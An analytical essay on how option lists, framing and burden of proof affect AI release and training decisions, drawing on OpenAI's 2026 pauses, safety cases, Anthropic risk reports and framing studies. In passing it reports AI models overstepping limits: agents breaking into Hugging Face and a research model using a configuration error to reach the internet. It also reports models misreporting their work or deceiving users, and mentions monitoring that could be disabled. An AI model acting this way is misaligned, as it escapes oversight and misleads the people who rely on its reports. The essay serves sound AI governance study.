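Decoys are fairly easy to remove. If one plan is at least as good as another on everything the board cares about, and better on at least one point, the board can delete the worse plan without losing anything. It should first check that the table covers everything that matters. A plan that is worse on delay and risk might be much easier to reverse, in which case it isn't a decoy.

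### Release now or fall behind

A missing option is harder to deal with because it can lead even a board that reasons perfectly to a worse decision. Suppose the board scores benefits and harms in the same units. Releasing a model brings 100 units of benefit and 60 of expected harm, for a net gain of 40. Not releasing it brings neither, so the board correctly chooses to release. But suppose the board was never shown a third option, giving access to a small group of vetted users, which would bring 70 units of benefit and 10 of expected harm. That option's net gain of 60 is 20 units more than the board got by releasing the model.

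"Release now or fall behind" is a list of this kind. It oddly pairs an action the board can take with a prediction about competitors. The prediction might be right, but the phrase covers both a two-week delay and a year-long one, which would hardly do the same harm. It also describes waiting as a loss, which tends to make people more willing to gamble.

A fuller list would include at least these options, all of which OpenAI used in some form in 2026:

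- Limited access. OpenAI planned to give Astra's advanced cybersecurity functions to a small group of testers at first, then expand access for defensive work through a programme called Daybreak Blue.
- Release without certain capabilities. At launch, ordinary users could ask Astra to review code for security flaws but not to create exploits, according to Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check*.
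- Delay for a named test. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes alignment evaluations that could block a model from internal use, followed by a period of restricted use before staff could widely use it as a coding agent.
- Further safeguards. OpenAI extended its internal monitoring for unauthorized actions to customers' use of Astra with tools, which took a lot of computing power.
- No release. OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra.

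Another option is to switch off an existing model. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI had deactivated an unreleased model that played a key role in the Hugging Face attack.

These options have drawbacks that an honest list would include. OpenAI warned that Astra's safeguards might interrupt legitimate work, even work unrelated to cybersecurity. The tradeoff between safety and usefulness became sharper with GPT-6.2 Astra in November. Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad* (2026) reports that the new model ran code of its choosing in 53.5% of attempts on a set of recent browser flaws, compared with 31.5% for GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI tightened the default restrictions and acknowledged that this made GPT-6.2 less useful than its predecessor for permitted cybersecurity work.

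### Partial pauses and a shelved model

A developer can choose options between stopping training and carrying on, and OpenAI used several. Campus Technology's *OpenAI Pumps Brakes on Frontier AI Training After Hugging Face Breach* (2026) quotes the company as saying that after its two-week pause in the summer, it ran smaller training jobs to check the models' behaviour and its safeguards, but kept the largest planned run on hold. When OpenAI restarted a large run on 28 August, it was still holding back some smaller experiments.

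A second pause followed in September, after a research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access. The pause lasted 11 days, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. OpenAI resumed training on 1 October without internet access, and said it would keep training offline until it had adequate safeguards.

Another possible condition for restarting was an outside check. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that METR and another safety organization, Redwood Research, had found weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems in a pilot review earlier in the year. OpenAI told them it had patched the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards. Three weeks after the restart, the two organizations said they hadn't verified the fixes. Waiting for them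 to do so might not have been worth the delay, but it should have been included among the options.

The decision on GPT-6.1 Astra is the clearest case of a developer choosing not to release a finished model. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Cancels GPT-6.1 Astra Debut After Tests Flag Safety Concerns* explains that the model gave up less often on hard tasks but was worse at staying within its authority and at telling users what it had done. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, reports that Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, called this kind of decision a "trade-off". She or the company could have given the public more detail. The Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns* notes that the model did worse than its predecessor on two safety evaluations, which the original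 news report didn't name.

OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra seven weeks later. Its system card, quoted in thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, describes the model as similar to GPT-6 Astra on most alignment evaluations but more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting its work. That sounds related to one of the faults that had stopped GPT-6.1. The fault may have been milder this time, or OpenAI may have accepted more of it. Outsiders would need comparable results for GPT-6.1 and GPT-6.2 Astra to tell.

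### What is known about the options OpenAI's leaders saw

The public knows what OpenAI decided and some of its reasons, but not which alternatives the Safety Advisory Group presented with its recommendation, who had ruled out other options beforehand, or what would have happened if the CEO had done nothing.

*Path to Astra* describes the restrictions OpenAI chose but not the alternatives it weighed. That account is consistent with the CEO having seen either a full range of options, from immediate release to indefinite delay, or a single plan to approve or reject. It also isn't publicly known whether anybody proposed giving GPT-6.1 Astra to a small group of testers instead of shelving it.

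The 2026 decisions show that the intermediate options are practical, since OpenAI carried them out. Those decisions are much weaker evidence that OpenAI's decision-makers routinely see such options.

### The duty to present alternatives in environmental review

Since 1970, the US National Environmental Policy Act has required federal agencies to publish an environmental impact statement before they carry out or permit a project that would significantly affect the environment. The statement must cover alternatives to the project. Regulations issued in 1978 called this section the heart of the document. They required agencies to evaluate all reasonable alternatives, to include taking no action, and to explain briefly why they had dropped any others from detailed study.

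The law requires an agency to consider the options publicly before choosing one, but it doesn't require the agency to choose the least harmful.

An alternative counts only if it serves the project's purpose, so whoever defines that purpose can narrow the list of alternatives. In *Citizens Against Burlington v. Busey* (1991), the Federal Aviation Administration was reviewing an airport expansion in Toledo, Ohio, for a company that wanted a cargo hub there. The agency defined the goal as helping to launch a cargo hub in Toledo, then studied only two options in detail, approving the expansion and doing nothing. Opponents argued that the hub could go elsewhere, but that would not have met the agency's goal, and a federal appeals court upheld the review. The court also warned that an agency may not define its goal so narrowly that only one option could meet it.

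Another appeals court enforced that limit in 1997, in *Simmons v. US Army Corps of Engineers*. The Corps had assumed that two water systems in southern Illinois had to share one source, which favored a new dam and reservoir. It had never examined whether each system could use a different source. The court found that the Corps had defined the project's purpose too narrowly.

Congress loosened the rules in 2023, when it amended the act to require a "reasonable range" of alternatives that are technically and economically feasible and meet the project's purpose and need. If one alternative is to take no action, the agency must also analyse any environmental harm that would result. The amendments also required agencies to let project sponsors draft the statement under supervision, which brings the process closer to AI oversight, where the developer writes the submission.

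In February 2025 the White House Council on Environmental Quality withdrew the regulations that had applied to all agencies, effective in April. Each agency now follows the National Environmental Policy Act and its own procedures. The act still requires agencies to present alternatives, but it refers to the option of taking no action less directly than the old regulations did. An agency's own procedures may still require that option. In May the Supreme Court told judges, in *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County*, to defer substantially to agencies on questions such as which alternatives are feasible, so opponents will probably find it harder to persuade a court that a list of alternatives is too short.

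An AI developer could shorten its list of options in the same way as the aviation agency. If a release paper gives the purpose as "making the model available to all paying customers this quarter", neither limited access nor a long delay would meet it. If the purpose is to help defenders fix software flaws before attackers find them, which OpenAI describes as central to its safety approach, access for vetted defenders becomes one of the strongest options. A board that wants a real choice should therefore examine the stated purpose before it compares the options.

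### Who should shorten the list

Somebody has to narrow the options before they reach a board, because four release dates, five levels of access and six safeguards that can each be on or off make 1,280 possible plans, too many for any board to compare. The developer also knows best which plans would work. An outsider might propose a monitoring system whose running costs exceed the model's revenue, or a delay for a test that nobody has built yet. OpenAI arrived at restricted access, partial pauses and offline training itself, which counts in favour of trusting developers to narrow the options.

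That seems right about feasibility, but knowing what can be built doesn't settle how much delay a given reduction in risk is worth. A developer may also call an option impractical when the option is only expensive.

Offline training is a good test of the objection. After the July breach, OpenAI reduced its models' connections to the internet but kept some for metrics, logging and authentication, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks*. OpenAI cut off access entirely only after the September escape. By then, its own testing agents had found vulnerabilities in almost all the services it had kept.

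OpenAI may have considered offline training in July and judged that it would cost too much, which could have been reasonable given what it knew then. But that was a judgement about how much risk to accept, and a board could make it only if offline training was among its options. A developer can reasonably leave out a plan that it can't build, or one that is worse than another plan in every respect. If a plan would work but would take more time or money, leaving it out takes the decision away from the board.

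## Arguing that a system is safe or reporting how risky it is

Even a board with a full list of options needs a rule for what to do when the evidence is inconclusive. The burden of proof determines who must supply the evidence, and therefore who loses if it is inconclusive. A review can require the developer to show that a model is safe, or require doubters to show that it is dangerous. Both rules lead to the same decision when there is plenty of evidence, but they can lead to opposite decisions when there is little.

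The same test results can lead a company to block or permit a release, depending on who has the burden of proof. Suppose the company will accept a model that takes a dangerous action in at most 1% of tasks, and testers see none in 30 trials. If the developer has to show with 95% confidence that the model is within the limit, the release is blocked, because the developer would need 299 clean trials. Even a model that fails 9% of the time would pass all 30 trials about 6% of the time. If the doubters have to show with the same confidence that the model is over the limit, the release is permitted, because they would need at least two failures in the 30 trials.

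A board can have good reasons for choosing either rule. If wrongly releasing a model would do 20 times as much harm as wrongly delaying it, the board should release the model only when it is more than 20/21 (about 95%) sure that the model is acceptable. If the two mistakes are equally harmful, 50% is enough. The burden of proof becomes a framing problem when a submission's wording sets it and nobody has weighed the harm from each mistake. "Testers found no evidence of dangerous behaviour" could describe 30 trials or 3,000, and the wording can lead readers to treat a failure to prove danger as proof of safety.

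OpenAI adopted an unusually explicit rule of this kind in August 2026, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026). When its monitoring finds that a model has probably violated a critical security boundary, staff should pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is a false alarm. The training run that OpenAI was holding back also had to wait for more evidence of alignment, that is, that its models do what their developers intend.

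### The night before the Challenger launch

On the evening of 27 January 1986, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the space shuttle's booster rockets, advised NASA not to launch Challenger the next morning. They feared that the rubber rings in the boosters' joints wouldn't seal properly in the cold. The coldest launch so far had been at 53°F, and the forecast was below freezing.

NASA managers challenged the recommendation. Hot gas had leaked past a seal on the 53-degree flight but also on one at 75 degrees, so the engineers couldn't prove that cold was to blame. Thiokol's managers asked for a break, talked among themselves and withdrew the objection, although their engineers still opposed the launch. Challenger broke apart 73 seconds into its flight, killing all seven people on board.

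Two participants later described a reversed burden of proof to the Rogers Commission, which investigated the disaster. Roger Boisjoly, one of the engineers, testified that they had to prove beyond doubt that the launch was unsafe, the opposite of a normal review. Robert Lund, Thiokol's vice president of engineering, testified that the company was used to defending its readiness to fly, but that evening he and his colleagues had looked for proof that the motor wouldn't work and couldn't find it.

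The usual demand for proof of safety would probably have stopped the launch, because nobody could have shown that the seals would work at 20 degrees below the coldest previous flight. Challenger is therefore better evidence than the Columbia slide that framing can change a safety decision. The evidence isn't conclusive, because Boisjoly and Lund were speaking after the disaster and NASA's managers denied applying pressure. The commission also concluded that Thiokol's managers had changed their position to accommodate a major customer, which they might have done wherever the burden of proof lay.

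The evidence presented that night was also weaker than it could have been, because the discussion concentrated on flights with damaged seals. When the commission looked at every flight, it found damage on 3 of the 20 warmer flights and all 4 of the colder ones. If temperature made no difference, the chance that all four cold flights would be among the seven damaged ones is about 1 in 300. That figure makes the evidence look somewhat stronger than it is, since the commission chose the dividing line between warm and cold flights after seeing the data. Still, with the full record, the engineers might have met even the burden of proof that NASA had placed on them.

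### How a safety case is built

A safety case puts the burden of showing that a system is safe back on the developer, but only for a particular use. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) ties a safety case to a given context, so a case for a chatbot that only answers questions wouldn't cover the same model once it can run code.

Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, work through an example from cybersecurity. The main claim is that deploying a model does not pose unacceptable cyber risk. To support it, the developer has to deal with kinds of attack that nobody has thought of yet, which it can't test for. It argues instead that it would react quickly if one appeared. The table shows that part of the case, slightly simplified:

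| Part | What it is | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | What the developer wants the reader to accept | The developer can detect a new kind of AI-enabled attack and take the model offline within 7 days |
| Argument | The reasoning that connects the evidence to the claim | Detection takes at most 1 day, revising the safety case 5 days and shutdown 1 day |
| Evidence | The facts that support the argument | A successful test of the shutdown procedure |
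| Defeater | A specific reason to doubt another part | Earlier attacks, made without AI, went unnoticed for many weeks |

Another defeater in the example is evidence that managers ignored the shutdown procedure because they were under pressure to keep the system online. A developer can refute a defeater with further evidence, or concede the point and change the system or the argument, for instance by giving an independent body authority over shutdowns. Under Assurance 2.0, the method Barrett and colleagues use, a claim counts as unsupported until the developer has dealt with every defeater against it, and so does every claim that depends on it, up to the main one. If some doubt remains, the developer has to assess it and accept it openly.

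The example is mostly an inability argument, a claim that a model can't cause the harm in question. A developer with a more capable model can argue that its controls prevent the harm, or that the model is trustworthy enough not to cause it. OpenAI could hardly make an inability argument about cyberattacks for GPT-6 Astra, because it placed the model at its Critical level. As models improve, developers will have to rely more on controls and trustworthiness, which are harder to test than inability.

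### Does arguing for safety bias the writer?

Supporters of safety cases start from the principle, as Buhl and colleagues put it, that developers should be able to explain why they think their systems are safe enough. A system card with 40 test scores leaves readers to work out how the scores lead to a decision. In a safety case, the developer has to write down each step of that reasoning, so a critic can identify the one that fails. For example, someone who doubts the seven-day claim can examine the assumption that detection takes one day.

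Critics also want the reasoning in the open, but they worry that people who know in advance which conclusion they have to reach will be biased towards it. Redwood Research expects safety cases to have "bad epistemic effects" on researchers, by putting them in the frame of arguing that a model is safe. Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, similarly argued in a 2011 working paper on safety-critical systems in general that people who set out to show that a system is safe tend to look for evidence that it is, and give too little weight to evidence that it isn't. She would rather have analysts search for ways the system could do harm. A risk report is closer to this, since whoever writes one can conclude that the risk is high and still have done their job.

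One reader of Redwood's blog doubted that the label would make much difference. The reader argued that researchers inclined to leave an extremely dangerous capability out of a safety case would be unlikely to include it in a risk report. That seems right about deliberate concealment, but motivated reasoning also affects honest people, who may stop looking too early or choose a test that is unlikely to reveal the problem. Barrett and colleagues warn that a developer could end up measuring a model's hacking ability on tasks that happen not to bring it out. In that case, the developer would have hidden nothing and every result in the safety case would be accurate.

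### The Nimrod safety case

The critics' best evidence is the safety case for the Royal Air Force's Nimrod fleet. On 2 September 2006, a Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan shortly after refuelling in mid-air, and all 14 people on board died. Fuel had most likely touched a very hot pipe. The safety case, which BAE Systems and the Ministry of Defence had drawn up between 2001 and 2005, should have identified this danger.

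Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who led the Nimrod Review, reported in 2009 that the safety case was full of errors. The people who wrote it assumed that the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for 30 years, so they treated the work as a box-ticking exercise. BAE Systems left 40% of the hazards open and 30% unclassified, but presented the work to its customer as complete without disclosing the scale of the gaps. The hot pipe was one of these hazards, and the ministry's team later rated it as tolerable on grounds that the review found plainly inadequate. QinetiQ, the independent adviser, approved the work without checking it properly.

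This is close to what Leveson and Redwood fear, because the people who wrote the case had their conclusion before they began the analysis. Safety engineers can reply that the writers didn't follow the method. Under Assurance 2.0, the open hazards would have left the main claim unsupported, so nobody could have presented the case as finished. Barrett and colleagues accept that a developer will argue for its own system. They compare the developer to a defence lawyer, whose bias is tolerable because a prosecutor argues the other side, and therefore want people inside and outside the company whose job is to find flaws.

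The reply is only partly convincing. The Nimrod safety case nominally had an outside checker, and a method that works only for conscientious people gives little protection against those who think the answer is obvious. But a risk report would have had the same weakness, because writers who were sure that the Nimrod was safe would presumably have reported a low risk.

Haddon-Cave's inquiry is the one critics of safety cases can cite most effectively. It supports their diagnosis, but he wanted to keep safety cases, rename them "risk cases", and make them shorter and easier to understand. He also warned authors against assuming that a system is safe and then collecting support for that conclusion.

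### Seven claims at 99.3%

A claim that a system "does not pose unacceptable cyber risk" reads the same whether the people making it are 60% or 99% sure. Barrett and colleagues tried to quantify that confidence for the seven-day claim, which has seven components. Three are findings that detection, revision and shutdown will each be fast enough. Three are assumptions that the evidence for each finding is sound. The last is that the three steps together are enough to establish the claim.

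All seven components have to hold. If they are independent, so that a failure in one makes a failure in another neither more nor less likely, confidence in the whole claim is the product of the confidence in each. For 95% confidence in the claim, with equal confidence p in every component:

p^7 = 0.95, so p ≈ 0.993

To be 95% sure of the claim, the developer would need to be about 99.3% sure of each component, since 0.993^7 ≈ 0.95. If it were 95% sure of each, it would be only 70% sure of the claim. The researchers' illustrative figures for the components range from 60% to 90%, which gives about 17% confidence in the claim. The seven-day claim is only a small part of a full safety case. A case with 70 such components would need about 99.93% confidence in each, and it is hard to see how anyone could be that sure of detecting an unknown kind of attack within a day.

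The independence assumption probably doesn't hold. The same team and budget may support both monitoring and shutdown, so a staff shortage could weaken both. If components tend to fail together, multiplying gives too low a figure. With 95% confidence in each of the seven, the true figure could be anywhere from 65%, if no two ever fail together, to 95%, if they always fail together. The developer can't be more confident in the whole claim than in its weakest component, however the components are related.

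The calculation also produces lower confidence for more thorough arguments. A developer that spells out 20 assumptions will report less confidence than one that spells out 5 and leaves the rest unstated, even though the longer argument is easier to check. Assurance 2.0 lets assessors raise the figure to adjust for this, but the adjustment is subjective. Where possible, it's better to find a second argument for the same claim. If either argument would be enough by itself, and each independently has an 80% chance of being sound, the developer can be 96% confident. Barrett and colleagues agree with the method's inventors that the numbers are more useful for comparing versions of an argument than for judging how far to trust it.

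Confidence in an argument is also different from the risk that the argument describes. As an invented example, suppose a developer is 95% confident in an argument that the yearly chance of a catastrophe is 0.1%. If the argument is wrong, the chance is 2%. The overall chance is then 0.95 × 0.1% + 0.05 × 2%, or about 0.2%, nearly double the developer's estimate. A small doubt about an argument can therefore matter as much as the risk the argument estimates.

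A developer could expose such doubts by making a weaker claim. It could argue that the chance of a model causing cyber damage above a stated number of dollars is no more than a stated percentage, rather than that the model poses no cyber risk. The developer would probably have more confidence in that argument, and the reader would learn how much risk remains. A safety case that makes such a claim is very similar to a risk report.

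### Presenting confidence to executives

Barrett and colleagues assume that the executive or regulator who makes the final decision may have little time or technical training. They recommend a diagram that, alongside the numerical confidence, rates the quality of the evidence, the quality of the argument and the agreement among experts with different incentives. In their mock-up the numerical confidence is low, which they expect would prompt the decision-maker to ask questions. They also want the document to define "unacceptable risk" as a probability of losing more than a stated amount of money or number of lives.

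They advise using negative framing. A submission should tell executives that a harm has a 10% chance of happening, not that it has a 90% chance of not happening, because the positive version may encourage them to take risks. They support this with a 2011 study by Peters, Hart and Fraenkel of how people respond to information about a drug's side effects. A patient considering a medicine reads about a personal risk, usually as a single figure and without specialist knowledge. An executive considering a release, by contrast, weighs commercial benefits against harm that will mostly fall on other people, and has staff who can explain the figures.

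For some decisions, negative wording might even make a board less cautious. In the disease problem, people became more willing to gamble when they read about deaths instead of lives saved. A board choosing between a certain setback, such as a month's delay, and an uncertain harm is in a somewhat similar position. If the submission describes both as losses, the board may become more willing to risk the release. Negative framing could still be sensible for a single risk figure when the drafter intends to encourage caution, but the evidence doesn't justify it as a general rule for boards. Barrett and colleagues also recommend testing visual summaries in randomized trials with the intended audience. Testing wording the same way would provide a much better basis for advice on it.

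### Anthropic's risk reports and METR's reviews

Anthropic has been publishing risk reports, which critics of safety cases prefer. In a 2025 pilot report, it concluded that there was a "very low, but not fully negligible" risk of its models acting on their own in ways that contribute substantially to a catastrophe. It published two reviews with the report, one by its own staff and one by METR. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), which covers a similar report on Claude Opus 4.6, found that Anthropic had generally represented the evidence clearly but that some parts needed more analysis.

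METR was much more critical of a section in Anthropic's February 2026 risk report on automated research and development. A model that automated this work could speed up dangerous technologies, including AI itself. Anthropic concluded that the risk of Opus 4.6 causing a catastrophe this way was very low. Most of the relevant tests had become too easy for Opus 4.6, so the company relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees.

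The wording of Anthropic's employee survey made a reassuring result more likely, according to METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026). Employees read in the introduction that their answers would help rule in or rule out ASL-4, a level that would require stronger protections. The key question was whether the model, with modest improvements to its tools, could replace an entry-level researcher within three months. This question appeared in a table about capabilities "that we don't expect to see", and the lowest answer was a probability of less than 50%. Five employees at first chose a different answer. Anthropic contacted them to clarify their answers, then reported that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold.

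An employee who thought the chance was 45% and one who thought it was 0.1% would have given the same answer. Even if every participant had chosen the lowest option, the result wouldn't have supported a rating of "very low". One of the five employees never directly answered the question, and METR objected that Anthropic had counted the missing answer as a no. In effect, the danger counted only if an employee affirmed it, so the burden of proof had shifted to those who doubted the system was safe, even though the report was free to reach any conclusion.

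METR still agreed that the risk was very low, based on its own tests of Opus 4.6 and months of public use without credible reports that the model had automated a field of research. METR wrote that it would probably have disagreed based on the original report's evidence alone. It didn't think Anthropic had put strong pressure on the five employees, though it had seen only summaries of those conversations. It removed its objection to the miscount in an updated review because it expected Anthropic to correct the text.

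The flawed section shows that evidence can be one-sided even when authors don't have to conclude that a system is safe, but one example can't show whether a safety case would have been better or worse. If Anthropic had needed a convincing safety case before release, METR's finding that the evidence was inadequate would have been a reason to hold the model back until better evidence arrived. Instead, METR's review came out in May, when Opus 4.6 had been in public use for months. Anthropic also had the right to veto the review's publication. It didn't use the veto or redact anything, and METR hopes to limit the company's control to redactions in future.

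Anthropic's August 2026 report is better evidence for the format. According to Clubic's *Anthropic découvre un trou de 11 mois dans la sécurité de ses IA*, the company disclosed that filters meant to block conversations about biological weapons had been off for 11 months on platforms where contractors rate its models' answers. The lapse involved about 50,000 contractors and 133 million exchanges. Anthropic later had a model check all of the exchanges, and staff then examined a few dozen suspicious ones by hand and found no clearly malicious use. The company still raised its rating of chemical and biological risk from "very low" to "low but not negligible" because it concluded that other such failures were now more likely to exist. If the report had only claimed that the risk was acceptable, that claim might not have changed.

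Anthropic also had Claude Mythos 5 review the report's section on misalignment. The model judged no statement to be knowingly false, but it judged one passage more reassuring than the facts supported. The passage cited a mechanism for excluding certain data but omitted that the mechanism had repeatedly failed for a collection of alignment research. A company's own model is a poor substitute for an outside reviewer, even though it caught this omission.

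Readers of the public version would struggle to do the same for the monitoring of Anthropic's models. Anthropic acknowledged that the monitoring had gaps and that there were simple ways to disable it, but it described the specific weaknesses only in the unredacted version (ai.rud.is, 2026). It reasonably wanted to keep them out of search engines and training data, but the public cannot judge how serious they are. According to thezvi's *Anthropic Risk Report*, the Long-Term Benefit Trust could have requested an outside review of the report but had not done so.

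### OpenAI's proposal for training runs

OpenAI has moved towards safety cases instead. In its September 2026 proposal to require structured safety documents during frontier training, OpenAI called full safety cases an "aspirational north star". It acknowledged they would be hard to make as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of AI capability brings unexpected complexity. Its early guidelines cover technical safeguards, day-to-day operations and investigations of model misbehaviour. By November, OpenAI said it had introduced safety cases and was requiring stronger evidence of aligned behaviour throughout training.

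Asking for the argument during training makes sense, since a model can do damage before anyone releases it, as OpenAI's agents did when they broke into Hugging Face. But a developer has less evidence at that stage, because it has to use tests of earlier versions and smaller runs to argue about a model that is still changing. The evidence will often be inconclusive, and whether training continues will then depend on who has the burden of proof.

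OpenAI's proposal doesn't settle who bears that burden. Requiring a document before a run continues is weaker than requiring one that convinces a sceptical reviewer, because a team could meet the first requirement with a poor argument. OpenAI said it was working on a framework to codify these practices. If the framework specifies that an inconclusive safety case stops the run, the burden will be on the developer. If it only requires staff to complete the document and get it reviewed, OpenAI could repeat the mistake of the Nimrod safety case.

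## How far professional reviewers are swayed

Most of the framing experiments described so far used students or members of the public. Researchers have run similar experiments on development officials, regulators, politicians, doctors and economists. The results mostly suggest that people who judge evidence for a living, as AI reviewers do, are still swayed by its wording. Professionals tended to respond to wording much as other people do when a question had no right answer, and training helped more when it had one. These results may not carry over to AI reviewers, because the participants usually had minutes, while some AI reviewers have weeks and can ask for the data.

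### Officials and the disease problem

For its *World Development Report 2015*, the World Bank gave its own staff the disease problem. The International Growth Centre's *Focusing behavioural economics on development professionals* reports that 75% chose the certain option when the problem described lives saved, and 34% did when it described deaths.

The fuller study came from Banuri, Dercon and Gauri (2019), in *Biased Policy Professionals*. It also covered the Department for International Development (DfID), the British ministry then in charge of foreign aid. The researchers invited random samples from both organizations, and 2,053 people at the bank and 825 at the ministry answered at least part of an online survey. In their version of the problem, a disease will infect 12,000 people. The health authorities can save 4,000 of them for certain or take a one-third chance of saving everyone.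 The table compares the results with those of other groups:

| Who answered | Chose the certain option, "saved" version | Chose the certain option, "die" version | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students in the original experiment | 72% | 22% | 50 points |
| Average of more than 40 later studies | 63% | 41% | 22 points |
| World Bank staff | 75% | 34% | 41 points |
| World Bank and DfID staff together | 78% | 35% | 43 points |
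| European students and professionals | 62% | 30% | 32 points |

The officials' gap is about twice the average of the later studies, so officials are unlikely to be immune to framing. This doesn't establish that they are easier to sway than other people, because the studies differed in their wording and stakes.

Banuri and colleagues acknowledge that the "saved" version never stated that the people who weren't saved would die. Some readers may have assumed that those people would recover, so the two versions were not strictly equivalent. The researchers argue that this should have made the gamble more attractive in the "saved" version and so narrowed the gap, but they are guessing how people read the question. The certain options were also described incompletely, as in the original experiment, and DeKay and Dou's work suggests that this accounts for part of the effect.

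The choices were also hypothetical, though the setting was fairly realistic because the survey overlapped with the 2014 Ebola epidemic and many participants advise governments on similar evidence.

The World Bank's *Policy professionals can't defeat their own biases*, a short summary of the research, misstates the size of the effect. It describes staff as "45% more likely" to choose the gamble when they read about deaths, but the gap was about 45 percentage points after adjusting for age, job and other factors. In relative terms, staff were nearly three times as likely to choose the gamble in the version about deaths (65%) as in the other version (22%).

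Elected politicians don't seem to be harder to sway than other people. In *Nonrepresentative Representatives* (2018), Sheffer, Loewen and colleagues gave decision tasks to serving politicians in Belgium, Canada and Israel. Framing strongly affected how much risk the politicians took. They also stuck with whichever option the researchers presented as the status quo more often than other people did, and were more willing to continue a failing project because of what it had already cost.

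### Whether expertise helps

Banuri and colleagues found that health specialists, economists and senior staff were about as likely as their colleagues to choose the gamble. This doesn't show whether expertise protects against framing, because health specialists could have ignored the wording completely and still have chosen the gamble as often overall. To find out, researchers need to compare how much the wording changed experts' choices with how much it changed everyone else's.

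Kuehnhanss and colleagues made that comparison with 127 European students and professionals. They counted 59 participants as highly qualified, meaning that they had at least five years of university study and some work experience. The table gives the share who chose the certain option in three economic policy scenarios, first with positive wording and then with negative wording:

| Scenario | Highly qualified | Gap | Everyone else | Gap |
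|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bailing out an EU country | 77%, then 25% | 52 points | 73%, then 45% | 28 points |
| A trade agreement | 77%, then 41% | 36 points | 63%, then 59% | 4 points |
| Jobs in an industry | 70%, then 59% | 11 points | 85%, then 46% | 39 points |

The better-qualified group was more sensitive to the wording in two of the three scenarios. Few people answered each version, so chance could explain a lot of this, and no measure of expertise had a consistent effect. The study is also a weak test of specialist knowledge, because only about 6% of the participants were public officials, and a degree plus a few years of work doesn't make someone an expert on bailouts.

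Doctors' expertise doesn't seem to have protected them from framing effects. Tversky and Kahneman reported that in an experiment on surgery and radiation for lung cancer, the framing effect was no smaller among experienced physicians than among patients.

Kühberger's 1998 analysis, however, suggested that experts are susceptible to framing, but perhaps less so than students. An experiment on experimental economists, who were spending real money, supports this. In *Are experimental economists prone to framing effects?*, Gächter, Orzen and colleagues (2009) varied how a conference described its registration fee. Some people were told of a discount for registering early and others of a penalty for registering late, although the fees were the same. Among doctoral students, 93% of those told of a penalty registered early, compared with 67% of those told of a discount. The wording made no significant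 difference to senior economists.

That is encouraging, but experimental economists are unusual experts, since many of them study effects like this one. Employers may also have paid the fee for senior economists, which would have given them less reason to care about it. Someone skilled at finding flaws in a model's safeguards isn't necessarily as resistant to framing.

Kuehnhanss and colleagues also report a null result on a question that closely resembles the choice between reporting a block rate and a leak rate. Participants chose between two economic policies, one with lower inflation and one with higher employment. Some read that employment would be 90% or 95%, and others that unemployment would be 10% or 5%. In Quattrone and Tversky's original 1988 experiment, 46% of those who read about employment chose the policy with more jobs, compared with 64% of those who read about unemployment.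 In the repeat, the figures were 44% and 53%, and neither differed significantly from an even split.

This result is weaker evidence against a framing effect than it looks. The 9-point gap was in the same direction as the original 18-point gap. With 127 participants, its margin of error is at least 17 points, so the true effect could have been zero or as large as in the original experiment.

### Reading data that has a right answer

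Reviewers also have to work out what test results mean, and some answers are simply wrong. Banuri and colleagues tested this by giving officials a small table of data. In one version, the table gave results for a skin cream:

| | Rash got better | Rash got worse |
|---|---|---|
| Used the cream | 223 | 75 |
| Didn't use the cream | 107 | 21 |

Only 75% of the people who used the cream got better, compared with 84% of those who didn't, but at a glance the cream seems to work because 223 is by far the largest number. Other officials saw the same four numbers in a table about whether raising the minimum wage had increased the incomes of the poor. The researchers also swapped the column labels for half of each group, so that the data supported the opposite conclusion.

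Among officials who read about the skin cream, 65% got the answer right. Only 45% did when the data was about the minimum wage, which is worse than chance. Officials with the strongest views on inequality were also 6 or 7 percentage points less likely than those with neutral views to read a result correctly when it contradicted their politics.

Officials with an economics degree were about 7 percentage points more likely to get the answer right, and each extra correct answer on a three-question reasoning test was associated with an increase of about 5 points. Specialists in poverty did no better than their colleagues. The change of topic lowered accuracy by 20 points, so an economics degree offset only about a third of that drop.

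An AI reviewer could make a similar mistake. A reviewer already convinced that a model is harmless might notice that it resisted 223 attacks and not check what share of the attacks that was. But a colleague can show the reviewer the mistake by working out the percentages from the table.

### Discussion among people who read the same version

Most reviewers discuss a submission with colleagues before they decide. To find out whether discussion helps, Banuri and colleagues ran a follow-up with 81 DfID economists at their annual retreat. Each economist answered the questions alone in the morning, then again in pairs in the afternoon after discussing them.

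Discussion increased correct readings of the data by 12%. According to the World Bank's summary, discussion in the follow-up also removed staff's tendency to favor continuing a project when more money had already been spent on it. In the main survey, staff considered a $500 million project that was unlikely to achieve anything. On average, they put the likelihood of continuing to fund it at 40% if 30% of the money had been spent, and at 49% if 70% had.

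Discussing the problem in pairs didn't reduce the framing effect. Working alone, the economists were 17 percentage points more likely to choose the gamble when they read about deaths rather than lives saved, and the gap was slightly larger among pairs. Banuri and colleagues suspect this is because the disease problem has no right answer. Someone who reads a table correctly can prove it to a partner, but nobody can prove that the gamble is better or worse than the certain option.

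Their explanation is plausible, but 39 pairs were too few to test it properly. If about half of the pairs answered each version, the gap between versions has a margin of error of roughly 30 points, so the researchers could not have told whether discussion halved the framing effect or doubled it. Even the 17-point gap in the morning has a margin of about 20 points. That gap is also smaller than the 43-point gap in the main survey, which may mean that these economists were harder to sway than their colleagues to begin with.

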